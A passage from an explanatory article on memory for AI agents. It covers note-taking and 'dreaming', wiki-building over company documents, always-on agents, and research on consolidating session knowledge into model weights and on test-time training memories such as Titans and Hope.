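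Dreaming uses extra computation, and according to *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), constantly checking every memory would take too much. Some false and outdated notes will remain, so Anthropic doesn't expect notes to replace searching the original records.

### When a wiki beats a search

Dreaming can also build a new structure on top of the notes. Anthropic tested this on the internal documents of Stainless, a software company it acquired in May. The roughly 350,000 files held 420 million tokens, 420 times the capacity of a million-token context window. Over 128 sessions, agents running Opus 5 explored the files, wrote linked wiki pages, merged duplicates and checked statements against the sources. Each session built on earlier work, and the agents coordinated through a shared log.

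Anthropic then asked 25 questions about the collection and measured what share of the scoring criteria the answers met. An agent that used only the wiki scored 13% after two sessions of dreaming and 48% after all 128, below the 53% that an agent got from search alone. Combining the finished wiki with search scored highest, at 61%, and saved about 20,000 tokens per question, as 机器之心 reports. The eight-point advantage over search alone is encouraging but not conclusive, because the test had only 25 questions.

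Building the wiki also uses tokens. If each of the 128 sessions used 500,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the wiki would have taken 64 million. At a saving of 20,000 tokens per question, it would take 3,200 questions to recover them. A company that consults its documents every day might ask that many in a few months, but for a one-off investigation the wiki would be worth building only if it led to better answers.

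Whether a wiki helps also depends on the type of question. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required information from several files, an agent that consulted a wiki scored 87%, compared with 73% for one that used only search. In another legal task, where a search could often find the answer in a single document, the wiki brought no clear benefit. In one case, the agents turned ten documents totalling 115 KB into 68 wiki pages totalling 203 KB, so the wiki did not condense its sources.

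How useful a wiki is also depends on what its builders think it is for. In a simulated company acquisition, several agents wrote contract terms into one shared table and overwrote each other's work. A legal brief based on this wiki contained 41 of the 57 facts the test looked for, or 72%. Anthropic then had Claude study the failures, revise the instructions for building the wiki and build it again. In the new version, each contract had its own page, written by a single agent, with the terms quoted word for word. 杨 reports that coverage rose to 100%. Claude had revised the instructions after studying failures on these same contracts, so a new set of contracts would be a better test of them.

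### Agents that wake up by themselves

None of this gets the corrected ledger to the auditor, because nothing happens until a session starts. Always-on agents are designed to solve this.

Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes an agent that sleeps most of the time and uses no tokens while asleep. An event wakes it and starts a session, in which the agent does its work and saves what should carry over before going back to sleep. The model runs in the same loop as in any other agent, but the software around it is different. The guide divides that software into an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions that limit what the agent may do, and an outbox that delivers its work to the user.

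The inbox is a durable list of events, such as an incoming email or a finished background job. Every source adds its events to the list, and a separate worker process picks them up from there. The list also records each event's status, so the program can recognise duplicates and see what is unfinished. If each event started the agent directly instead, a bank statement and an auditor's message arriving in the same minute might start two sessions that edit the same ledger. A crash might also lose one of the messages.

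Schedules have become a standard product feature. Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026) reports that Anthropic added scheduled runs to its agent service in public beta on 9 June. The guide attributes the growing interest in always-on agents to better judgement in recent models and lower costs. On one benchmark of long programming tasks, Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5.

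In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, the programmer Holloran (2026) describes a home set-up in which a small computer starts a Claude Code session five times a day to work on eight software projects. The agent sorts incoming problem reports, fixes failing automated tests, updates dependencies and builds features that Holloran requested the night before. It submits its changes to Holloran, who decides which to accept, and the next session continues from whatever has changed.

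This agent can pursue the same work for months with very little memory of its own. The open problem reports, failed tests and unreviewed changes are stored in the projects, so the agent can see what remains to be done each time it starts a new session. It keeps the same aims because this list of unfinished work carries over between sessions, and most of the list comes from Holloran.

An agent still needs a task list to keep its aims from one session to the next. Without one, a schedule would start the bookkeeping assistant every morning with nothing to pursue. An event gives it a reason to act, but only on that event. A standing task, such as reconciling the accounts every month, gives it a lasting aim, though one that somebody else chose. The promise to the auditor is a harder case because the assistant made it during a conversation. The assistant must recognise the commitment, add it to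 the list, and set a timer early enough to finish the ledger by 31 March. If it doesn't list the promise, the timers and the inbox can't make up for the omission.

### Training a model to write useful notes

So far, the models have mostly used general ability to write notes. HunterJay proposes training them for it directly. When a model finishes a task, the trainer would not score it straight away. The model would first write short memories, which later sessions always load, and longer documentation, which they can look up. New copies of the model would then attempt other tasks with these notes, and the reward would depend on how well they did. In simplified form:

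reward = average score of the later copies − *λ* × length of the memories

Here *λ* sets how heavily length counts against the model. HunterJay's rough guess is that 89% of the later tasks should resemble the original, 10% should be unrelated and 1% should be identical. The unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore its notes. HunterJay cites Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that tended to bring up whatever was in its notes, even when it was irrelevant.

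The penalty on length matters because loaded memories accumulate. HunterJay imagines a million-token window with half reserved for the current task. Ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of memories, would fill the other half in 50 days. The agent would then be loading about 80 times as much text as Claude Code loads from its memory file. A model might therefore stop following its notes well before it ran out of room for them.

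HunterJay had not tested the proposal, but researchers have tested parts of it. *Mem-α* (2025) trains a model to build a memory as it reads a series of conversations. The model starts with an empty memory and can insert, update or delete entries after each part. A separate system then uses the final memory to answer questions, and the reward depends partly on the answers. The training therefore rewards notes for being useful later, but only for answering questions about past conversations, which is easier than using them in new work.

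It is also hard to tell whether better answers come from better notes or from the model that reads them. An earlier method, Memory-R1, left this unclear because it trained the model that manages the memory together with the model that answers from it. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) trains only the model that writes the notes and keeps the answering model fixed. It also traces good answers back to the notes that supported them and penalizes memory growth.

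*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) is closer to HunterJay's proposal in one respect, because it rewards the model for succeeding at the task itself. The model can create, search and revise ordinary files, and it learns by trial and error when doing so helps. A model with about four billion weights had the highest average success rate across the study's four environments, ahead of systems that used untrained memory or learned compaction. But the memory lasted for only one task, and the largest model in the study had nine billion weights.

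An agent can also be trained to read its notes well. In *MemHarness* (2026), an agent learns to use a retrieved memory as it is, adapt it or reject it. It rejected about 9% of memories in a simulated household and 56% in a simulated online shop, so it had not learned one fixed rule for both. Removing the description of the situation each memory came from lowered the success rate from 85.2% to 80.0% in the household and from 75.6% to 73.0% in the shop. This gives some support for writing "finance director, 14 Jan" beside the foundry rule, although attaching a random situation in the household lowered the success rate by only about one point.

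These experiments show that training can improve how models write and use notes, but none of them tests HunterJay's whole scheme, with separate later sessions and a mixture of similar and unrelated work. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) finds a similar gap in methods that train individual memory decisions, including *Mem-α*, because they do not explicitly model the long-term effects of what the agent stores. HunterJay mentions that longer training of this kind could also make notes so dense that people find them hard to read, if it rewards shorter notes and only copies of the model have to understand them.

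## How can what was learned in a session be written into the weights?

An agent that relies on notes has to reread them every session and recognise each time that they apply. Consolidating the notes into the weights would remove both steps. After a night of training, the bookkeeping assistant would date the foundry's invoices correctly with no note in its context. Several methods achieve this to some degree, nearly all of them on small models. It is difficult because a transcript doesn't come with a list of the questions people will later ask about it, and because every change to the weights can damage what the model already knew.

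### What the new weights should do

If the old model answers well with the session's text in its context, the new model should give the same answers without that text. Researchers call training for this goal context distillation. It adjusts the new weights to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over many questions:

*D*( *p*_old(answer | context, question) ‖ *p*_new(answer | question) )

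Here *p*_old is the probability that the model with its original weights gives an answer, *p*_new is the probability that the changed model gives it, the context is the session's text, and the question is something a user might ask later. Only the old model sees the context. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first:

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σₐ *p*(*a*) ln( *p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*) )

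The sum runs over all possible answers *a*. It is zero if both models give every answer the same probability, and large if the new model almost never gives an answer that the old one usually gave.

Suppose someone asks which date a foundry invoice carries. With January's transcript in its context, the old model gives "shipping date" a probability of 95% and "issue date" 5%. Without the transcript, the probabilities are 20% and 80%, so the divergence before training is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.20) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.80), or about 1.34. If training moves the new model to 90% and 10%, the divergence falls to about 0.02. In practice, programs compare the probabilities of each next token, not of whole answers.

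Anthropic used an early version of this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). It put a long prompt, meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless, before various texts and recorded the 50 most likely next tokens and their probabilities at every position. It then trained models to produce the same probabilities without the prompt. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) generalized the method by training a student model, which doesn't see the extra text, to imitate a teacher model that does.

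*Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) calls the training off-policy if the teacher writes the practice answers and on-policy if the student does. In on-policy training, the student writes an answer without the context, and the teacher's probabilities at each token show what the student should have written. This corrects the student's own mistakes, but the student has to keep writing new answers as it changes.

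The formula covers only questions about the session. A new model could match the old one perfectly on questions about the foundry but no longer be able to explain how sales tax works, so a good method also has to leave answers to unrelated questions unchanged.

### Why a raw transcript teaches so little

The simplest training material is the transcript itself. The model would learn to predict each token from the ones before it, as it did in its original training. This makes the model better at continuing January's conversation, but not necessarily at using the information in it. Every greeting counts as much in training as the foundry remark. If the assistant gave an invoice the wrong date and the finance director corrected it, the training also makes the wrong date more likely.

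Putting a transcript in the context has a different effect from training on it. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* describes prompting as conditioning the model on a text, and further training as changing the probabilities the model assigns to texts. A model can use a remark from the transcript as evidence when the transcript is in its context, whereas training on the transcript mainly makes the model more likely to produce similar transcripts.

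Fitting weights directly to a long conversation has achieved little in tests. Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, fitted a small set of extra weights to each conversation and then asked questions about it. They tested three models with two to seven billion weights. One answered 1% of the questions correctly, the same as without any memory of the conversations. The other two improved from 4% to 22% and from 3% to 9%.

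Plain statements of fact are not much better as training material. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model with seven billion weights on 100 Wikipedia passages and on statements that follow from them. The model then answered 26.5% of questions about the passages correctly, down from 28.2% before the training. They suggest that the model learned the facts as statements and could not retrieve them when asked about them from another direction.

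The same kind of training did help in another of their tests, on texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. The trained model answered 41.5% of the questions correctly, and the untrained one 29.5%. The questions were multiple choice, and it may be easier to recognise an answer than to produce it. The test used only 20 texts, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Practising the questions in advance

A nightly routine from Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, turns the day's conversations into practice for later ones. They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights:

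1. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, goes through the conversations three times and lists the facts, preferences and corrections in them.
2. For each item, Claude writes 20 short exchanges in which a user asks something and the assistant responds correctly. They range from direct questions to small tasks.
3. A program trains an adapter on all the exchanges, going through them eight times.
4. The next morning, the model starts with an empty context and the new adapter.

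An adapter of the usual kind, called LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix *W* frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that apart from a scaling factor

*W*_new = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. With a rank of 16, as in this study, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows. Together they contain 128,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as *W*.

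The 20 exchanges matter because a model that sees a fact in only one form may memorise the sentence and still fail to answer a question that is worded differently. Dennis and colleagues took this idea from a study by Allen-Zhu and Li. The routine only approximates the formula above, because it trains on Claude's written answers rather than the old model's probabilities.

The adapter was compared with repeated compaction on ten simulated software projects. Each project began with a conversation of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens, followed by three more of about 60,000 tokens each. Before each new conversation, a summary one-sixth as long replaced the existing context. The model then had to answer questions about the first conversation using the latest summary and the newest conversation. With the adapter, it had to answer the same questions without any context.

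| What the model had | Preferences | Corrections | Project facts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.8% | 9.1% | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Context after three compactions | 62.0% | 36.3% | 31.5% | 36.8% |
| Adapter only | 94.3% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 80.4% |
| The full first conversation | 91.1% | 93.0% | 89.3% | 90.1% |

Most of the damage from compaction comes from the first summary. The score fell from 90.1% to 43.2% in the first round and then only to 36.8% over the next two, each of which kept about 92%. At that slower rate, six rounds would leave about 29%. If every round had instead kept the same share, about 72% (the cube root of 0.368), six rounds would leave about 14%, hardly more than the model knew with no context.

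The comparison favours the adapter in several ways. Claude extracted about 920 items per project from the full conversations, while the summaries had much less room. The model was also never tested with those items in a searchable file, so the result shows that this adapter beats repeated summaries but leaves open whether weights beat notes. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the conversations, the practice exchanges and the test questions, and marked the answers, so the practice may have resembled the test more than a real user's questions would.

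One run costs about $5 and takes 1.5 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip, or 8.2 hours on a consumer graphics card. But each run trains a fresh adapter on everything so far, so the cost grows with the history. The longest history in the test was about 240,000 tokens. At 40,000 tokens a day, the bookkeeping assistant would accumulate 7.2 million tokens in six months, 30 times as many. A nightly run in June would then take about 45 hours on the A100.

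Training afresh also doesn't test whether a new update would overwrite an earlier one. The score stayed between 80% and 82% as the history grew, but only because the program trained on all the old material again each time. Dennis and colleagues did not measure whether the adapter weakened the model's general knowledge, programming ability or refusals of harmful requests.

The amount of practice seems to matter a great deal. Suri and Manocha tried a related method, in which a model writes practice material from a conversation and then trains on it, and the model scored only 4% to 10% on their questions. In the one case where they report the number of training steps, it was 31, compared with roughly 18,000 in the nightly routine. The models and questions differed too, so the number of steps may not explain the whole difference in scores.

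### Letting the model direct its own updates

In the nightly routine, people decided what the practice material should look like. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a method that trains the model to decide this itself. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which contains training data and sometimes training settings. A program uses the self-edit to train a copy of the model, then tests the copy on questions about the passage without letting it see the passage. If the answers improve, the original model is rewarded for that self-edit, so over many rounds it learns to write more useful ones.

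SEAL raised the share of correct answers about Wikipedia passages from 33.5% to 47.0%, and its self-edits worked better than training data written by GPT-4.1. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, including the software around the model. So far, experiments have restricted self-edits to training data and settings.

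Updating a model once for a single passage is much easier than adding one update after another. Wang and colleagues applied SEAL to 100 passages in a row. Just after learning a passage, the model correctly answered 13.7% of the questions about it. After the last update, it correctly answered only 1.3% of the questions about earlier passages. A model without these updates answers 28.2% correctly, so the updates had destroyed most of what the model already knew about these subjects.

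Their own method, Self-Consolidating Language Models, trains the model to choose where in its network each update should go:

1. The model reads a passage and names up to ten of its 28 layers.
2. A program attaches adapters to those layers and trains them on statements that follow from the passage.
3. The program tests the changed model on questions about this passage and all earlier ones.
4. The result determines the reward:

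reward = accuracy on the new passage − *λ* × average loss of accuracy on earlier passages

Here *λ* sets how much forgetting counts. During training, the program tries ten lists of layers for each passage, keeps the best update and uses the updated model for the next passage. After 50 passages, it returns to the starting model and trains it to prefer the lists that scored higher. The starting model has to learn choices that still work after many updates, because each update also changes the model that chooses the next layers.

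| Method | Correct just after learning a passage | Correct after all 100 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL, one passage after another | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |
| Chosen layers, forgetting ignored | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| Chosen layers, forgetting penalised | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Penalising forgetting clearly helped, but after the model had learned all 100 passages, it still answered questions about them worse than it had before reading any. Choosing which layers to change made a clear difference just after each update, but the model retained hardly more than it did when the last ten layers were always changed.

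The results on longer texts were better. Wang and colleagues gave the model texts in pieces of 2,048 tokens and updated its weights after each piece. The updated model answered 42.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, compared with 38.0% for the original model with the whole text in its context. On texts up to twice as long, the scores were 37.0% and 35.5%. These differences could be due to chance, since the first group had 40 texts and the second had 20.

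Training the model to choose layers takes a lot of compute. For two rounds of 50 passages with ten candidates each, the program has to train and test 1,000 trial adapters. After this training, the model needs only one adapter per passage. The updates must still happen in order, because each starts from the result of the last.

### Producing the adapter in one pass

Suri and Manocha's system, CLAM (November 2026), uses a second network, called a hypernetwork, that takes a user's sessions as input and outputs the weights of an adapter. The update itself therefore requires no training.

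The chat model first processes a session, and the hypernetwork compresses the resulting internal activity into a fixed number of slots. When the next session arrives, it updates each slot roughly as follows:

new slot = (1 − *g*) × old slot + *g* × information from the session

The hypernetwork calculates *g*, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each slot. A value near 0 preserves the slot's contents, and a value near 1 overwrites them. After the last session, the hypernetwork converts the slots into an adapter that is about 7 MB regardless of the number of sessions.

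The hypernetwork learned to do this in advance, through context distillation. Suri and Manocha generated about 900,000 training examples about invented people and events, with answers from a model that had the full history in its context. They then trained the hypernetwork to produce adapters that let the chat model give the same answers without the history. This training takes a lot of compute and is done only once per chat model, but each new chat model needs its own hypernetwork.

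Once trained, CLAM is fast. It took 10.3 seconds to build a memory of one long conversation for Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, compared with 175 seconds for the method that writes practice material and trains on it. But the adapter alone remembers little. This is how three chat models did on LoCoMo, a test with questions about ten long conversations:

| Chat model | Adapter only | Text search only | Both |
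|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 21.9% | 40.6% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.0% | 40.6% | 51.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 47.7% | 55.3% |

The adapter is most useful alongside text search. It added 12 to 15 points on questions where the search had missed the relevant passage. Even when the researchers supplied the right passages, it added about five points for the two smaller models, but none for Mistral. An adapter may give the model a general idea of who a person is and what they care about, which helps it interpret the text it retrieves.

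The adapter alone is bad at exact details, scoring between 5% and 10% on questions about when things happened. A fixed number of slots can't hold every date and name in a growing history, so the hypernetwork has to discard some of them.

It is also unclear how much information the slots carry from one session to the next. Emptying them before every session lowered the scores of the two smaller models by about five points. Mistral, the largest of the three, scored 24.1% with emptied slots and 23.8% with the slots intact, so this test shows no benefit from earlier sessions for that model.

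On a second test, with histories 4.5 times as long, the adapter's score fell to 15–16%. Ordinary training of all the weights beat the adapter on the shorter histories, scoring 33–39%, but scored only 5–8% on the longer ones. The main experiments measure only recall of conversations, so they don't show whether the adapter weakens other abilities.

### Alternating between waking and sleeping

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, compare consolidation to what the brain does at night. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the method on 27 October 2026, although a version of the paper had been public since September 2025. While awake, the model takes in new text, and some blocks of its weights change quickly and others slowly. (The next section explains how weights can change while a model reads.) Sleep moves what a fast block has learned into a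 slower one before the fast block changes again:

1. The program calculates the fast block's next change but does not apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the slower block and freezes everything else.
3. It trains the new weights until the model with the coming change behaves like the model before it. The practice text comes from the model itself, because no new data arrives during sleep.
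4. It applies the change and clears the extra weights that the fast block had collected in earlier sleeps.

The old model acts as the teacher here, as in context distillation, but the student is slightly larger. The added weights can store the new knowledge, so it doesn't have to overwrite older knowledge.

A second phase, which the paper calls dreaming, builds on SEAL. The model writes practice material about what it has recently learned, and the program discards most of it, keeping the pieces likely to change the weights most and a few random ones. The program then trains a separate copy of the model on each piece and rewards the original if the copy improves. This method changes the weights, unlike Anthropic's dreaming, which rewrites text notes.

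On SEAL's test with single Wikipedia passages, the full method scored 48.9%, compared with 46.7% for SEAL and 31.9% for the untrained model. When the model learned 200 passages in a single run, the scores were 46.2%, 43.2% and 31.9%, respectively. Without dreaming, the method scored only about 36% in both cases, so most of the gain came from the practice material rather than from moving knowledge between blocks.

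The language test is more informative about forgetting. Models with no previous training in Manchu or Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, learned to translate both into English, one after the other. A model relying only on its context lost most of its gains. With three stages of consolidation, the model translated nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. Ordinary training of the weights caused such severe forgetting in at least one language that the model did worse than the one relying on its context. The test used only two languages, though, and models with three or eight billion weights.

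A step of the sleep method takes four times as much compute as a step of ordinary training. Behrouz and colleagues argue that the method is still more efficient, because ordinary training took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same scores on three mathematics competitions. The model also grows, since each consolidation activates additional weights.

They also cite a warning from Kim and colleagues, who found that training a model to learn from a better-informed copy of itself lowered its performance on unfamiliar types of math problems by up to 40%. A teacher that already has the solution in its context expresses little doubt, and the student copies this confidence without having the solution. Similarly, if the bookkeeping assistant's teacher always had the director's remark in its context, the assistant might also sound certain about suppliers that nobody had told it about.

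### Does it carry over to related questions?

A consolidated fact should help with more than the question it directly answers. Someone might ask the assistant which date the foundry puts on its invoices, but more often the assistant will need to use that fact to work out which month's accounts should include goods that left on 30 June and were invoiced on 2 July.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, tested this in October. In their method, the model reads a context and writes questions that the context might help answer later. It answers them with the context available, and a program then trains a small set of new weights so that the model gives the same answers without it. As in *Training Plug-n-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation* (2025), the model without the context is also trained to match, in each layer, the internal activity of the model with the context.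 One version of the method adjusts existing layers, much as LoRA does, and the other adds new units to them.

They measure learning and forgetting separately. The consolidation rate is the share of the context's benefit that the model keeps after the context is gone:

consolidation rate = (new model without context − old model without context) / (old model with context − old model without context)

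If the old model scores 20% without the context and 80% with it, a new model that scores 65% without it has a consolidation rate of 75%, because it keeps 45 of the 60 points the context added. The retention rate is the new model's score on unrelated tasks divided by the old model's.

In the main test, a model with 14 billion weights learned 50 changed facts, one after another. The version with added units ended with a consolidation rate of 88.9% and a retention rate of 99.8%, far better than SEAL's results with sequences of updates. But the score depends strongly on the kind of question. Both versions answered about 95% of direct questions correctly, but when a question required an inference from the fact, the version with added units got 49.4% right and the other version got 30.7%.

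Most of this weakness was present just after the two versions learned each fact, when they answered 52.4% and 36.1% of the inference questions. Later updates lowered those scores by only a few points. Some of the questions may have been too hard for a model of this size even with the fact in its context. Still, a bookkeeping assistant with the same pattern would nearly always state the foundry rule correctly but might apply it to the June accounts only half the time.

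Other kinds of knowledge carried over better. The same model learned from the documentation of 15 recent Python packages and then had to write and debug programs with them. It kept 66% to 74% of the documentation's benefit, although the exact tasks were new. In a text-based household game, consolidated experience gave 128% to 133% of the benefit of having a summary of that experience in the context, on games the model had not played before. The training for the game included records of successful play, which may explain the larger benefit.

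Success depended on both the task and the model. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, completed 60.3% of customer-service tasks without any context and 64.7% with a summary of past experience. After consolidation, it completed 62.0% with one version of the method and 56.3% with the other, which was worse than before it learned anything. In the household game, both versions gave this model about the full benefit of the context, but a test of the game alone would not have revealed that one preserved 95% of its other abilities and the other only 23%.

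The low rate of forgetting in the test with 50 facts also depended on rehearsal. At each update, the program reran the model's old practice questions and trained it to keep its answers. After 25 further updates, the model still answered more than 96% of questions about the earlier facts. Without rehearsal, accuracy on those facts fell to 40.5% in the version with added units and 8.0% in the other, even though the weights that had stored the facts were frozen. Freezing these weights doesn't fully preserve the facts because weights trained later change the signals that reach the frozen ones and what happens to their output.

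### From fifty facts to months of work

The 50 facts total 809 tokens, less than a thousandth of a million-token context window. If the bookkeeping assistant learned ten things worth keeping every working day, it would reach 50 in a week and more than 1,200 by the end of June. None of these experiments tests a sequence that long, and the method that works best so far requires rehearsing a list of questions that grows with every update.

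The models tested were also small. Dennis and colleagues used models with seven billion weights, as did Wang and colleagues. Suri and Manocha used at most seven billion, and Behrouz and colleagues at most eight billion. Zhang and colleagues went up to 120 billion, though not in the test with 50 successive updates. One of their comparisons suggests that size helps. When GPT-OSS-20B learned all 15 Python packages together, it kept 45% to 59% of the documentation's benefit, down from more than 90% when it learned one package at a time. The version with 120 billion weights kept 73% to 80%, down from 82% to 85%. This comparison covers only one task, and the leading commercial models of late 2026 may behave differently.

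The tests also mostly measure recall of facts. In the comparison with compaction, 808 of the 1,146 questions were about details of a project, and only 154 were about avoiding an earlier mistake. The household game and the Python packages come closer to testing skill, but each episode or program is short. In none of these experiments does a model work for months, consolidate what it learned along the way and then make fewer errors on new work.

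Finally, most of these experiments start from material that the researchers know to be correct and useful. Zhang and colleagues leave it to other research to extract and check experience from ongoing work. In a real job, nobody marks which statements in the day's 40,000 tokens were true. If a remark was wrong, the nightly routine would write 20 exchanges that repeat the mistake and train on each one eight times.

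## Can a model's weights change while it reads?

The consolidation methods described so far train on a session after it has happened. Some networks instead change some of their weights as the text arrives, so the finance director's remark about the foundry would alter the bookkeeping assistant within moments. Researchers call the weights that change "fast weights" and the ones fixed by earlier training "slow weights". The general approach, known as test-time training, is attractive because fast weights have a fixed size, whereas the key-value cache grows with every token.

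### Learning a value from its key

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, added a small network to a language model to serve as its memory. As in attention, the model computes a key *k* and a value *v* for each token. The memory *M* takes a key as input and tries to produce the matching value. Its error on token *t* is

*ℓ*ₜ = ‖*M*ₜ₋₁(*k*ₜ) − *v*ₜ‖²

The memory then changes in two steps:

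*S*ₜ = *η*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ − *θ*ₜ∇*ℓ*ₜ

*M*ₜ = (1 − *α*ₜ)*M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ

In the second formula, *M* stands for the weights of the memory network. The other symbols are:

- ∇*ℓ*ₜ is the gradient, the direction in which a change to the memory's weights would increase the error fastest. The minus sign makes the memory move the opposite way.
- *θ*ₜ sets the size of the step.
- *S*ₜ is the whole change at token *t*. It includes a share *η*ₜ of the previous change, which is called momentum.
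- *α*ₜ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old memory that decays. At 0 the memory keeps everything, and at 1 it starts afresh.

A large gradient means the memory predicted the value badly, so Behrouz and colleagues call it "surprise". They add momentum because the words after a surprising remark may be important without being surprising. To read from the memory, the model computes a query and runs it through *M* without changing *M*.

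The model calculates *η*, *θ* and *α* for each token using slow weights. Ordinary training sets these weights beforehand, teaching the network what to store and when to forget, and only the memory changes in use. In a test of reasoning over long texts, the memory module scored 92.7%. Its score fell to 87.1% without momentum and 85.6% without decay.

### How a new memory damages an old one

A small example shows why forgetting is hard to avoid. Suppose the memory is two numbers, *w*, and its output for a key *k* is the product *w*·*k*, with momentum and decay switched off. The foundry's key is (1, 0) and its value is 1, which means that it dates invoices by shipping. After learning this, the memory is *w* = (1, 0), which recalls the foundry's value perfectly.

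Next comes a steel mill that dates its invoices by the day it issues them, so its value is 0. It resembles the foundry, and its key is (0.8, 0.6). The memory's output for the mill is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, which is 0.8 too high. A full correction (*θ* = 0.5 for keys of length 1) subtracts 0.8 times the mill's key:

(1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48)

The memory now gives the right answer for the mill, 0.36 × 0.8 − 0.48 × 0.6 = 0. But its answer for the foundry has fallen from 1 to 0.36, although nothing about the foundry has changed.

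A half-sized correction would leave the foundry at 0.68 and the mill at 0.4, so both answers would be wrong. The damage depends on how much the keys overlap. If the mill's key had been (0, 1), at right angles to the foundry's, the foundry's value would not have changed. But a memory whose keys have *d* numbers can hold only *d* keys at right angles to one another, and a long text has far more than *d* tokens.

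The two-number memory has room for both suppliers. The setting (1, −1.33) gives almost exactly the right answer for each, but one pass through the facts doesn't find it. After a second round of learning the foundry and then the mill, the foundry's value rises to 0.59, and after a third round it rises to 0.74. Rehearsal helped in the same way in the experiments with changed facts. A model that reads a text once gets this repetition only if the text repeats the facts. Attention avoids the problem by storing the two pairs separately.

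### How well the Titans memory works

The memory in Titans is a network with several layers, which can store more complicated relationships than *w* can. Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 170 million to 760 million weights on up to 30 billion tokens. One test was to find a number hidden in 16,000 tokens of text. The memory alone succeeded 80.2% of the time, compared with 5.4% for DeltaNet, a design whose memory follows essentially the same rule as *w*. The success rate rose to 97.4% when Titans put what it retrieved from the memory in front of the current stretch of text and applied attention to both.

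An independent attempt to reproduce the design had less encouraging results. Google had not released its code, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) wrote their own version for *Titans Revisited*. Adding the memory improved their models. In film recommendation, for example, a score for how high the right film ranked rose from 0.34 to 0.43. But when they froze the rest of the network and let only the memory keep learning from new articles, accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place. They suspect that the frozen part kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changed memory. Their models were tiny and read at most 512 tokens at a time, so the result is weak evidence about large models. Still, the test is close to what a persistent agent would need to do, which is to keep learning in its memory after the main training has ended.

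Researchers also dispute whether such memories work by storing values and looking them up. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, retrained a related language model with the sign of every memory update reversed, so that each step increased the recall error. The model predicted text slightly better, whereas taking more steps to reduce the recall error made predictions worse.

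They argue that the rest of the network learns to compensate for the reversed sign, and that the fast weights mix information from earlier tokens, which amounts to a simpler form of attention. If so, the fast weights still carry information from the earlier text, but a lower recall error is not evidence of a better memory. The experiments used other designs from the same family, not Titans itself.

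### Blocks that change at different speeds

As the comparison with amnesia suggests, a transformer has only a context that it soon loses and weights that never change after training. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz and colleagues fill the space between the two with a chain of feedforward blocks, the parts of a network that process each token after attention and hold much of its knowledge:

output = *B*ₙ(… *B*₂(*B*₁(*x*)) …)

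Each block keeps its weights fixed for its own set number of tokens, adds up the gradients as the model reads, and then makes one change. Suppose three blocks had intervals of 500, 5,000 and 50,000 tokens. At 40,000 tokens a day, the fastest would change 80 times a day, the middle one eight times, and the slowest less than once. If the steel mill overwrote the foundry's rule in the fast block, a slower block might still hold it, and the model could recover it from there. In their later work on sleep, Behrouz and colleagues concede that this only postpones forgetting, because the model has no more capacity than before.

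The full design, called Hope, combines these blocks with a version of Titans in which the parts that compute keys, values and step sizes also change during reading. A variant called Hope-Attention keeps ordinary attention and adds only the chain of blocks. It can start from an existing model. Behrouz and colleagues converted Llama 3 models with three billion and eight billion weights and trained them on another 15 billion tokens.

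They then ran the Manchu and Kalamang translation test that was later used on the sleep method. Ordinary in-context learning worked for each language separately but lost almost all its benefit when the model studied both in sequence. Each extra level of memory reduced this loss, and with three the model nearly matched the results of ordinary in-context learning on one language at a time. The test shows retention within a context, not from one session to the next.

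The largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights and learned from 100 billion tokens. It averaged 58.0% on tests of language and common sense, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer. Hope also scored 100% at telling whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, a task that requires updating a running result at every step. The transformer scored at most 46%.

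The advantage over Titans may not extend to Hope-Attention. *Proteus* (2026) later reported two comparisons. Hope-Attention scored 53.15% and Titans 52.65% in the first, and they scored 56.93% and 56.95% respectively in the second.

Exact recall is where ordinary attention still wins. These are the success rates of four designs, trained from scratch, at finding items hidden in 16,000 tokens:

| What the model had to find | Transformer | Titans | Hope | Hope-Attention |
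|---|---|---|---|---|
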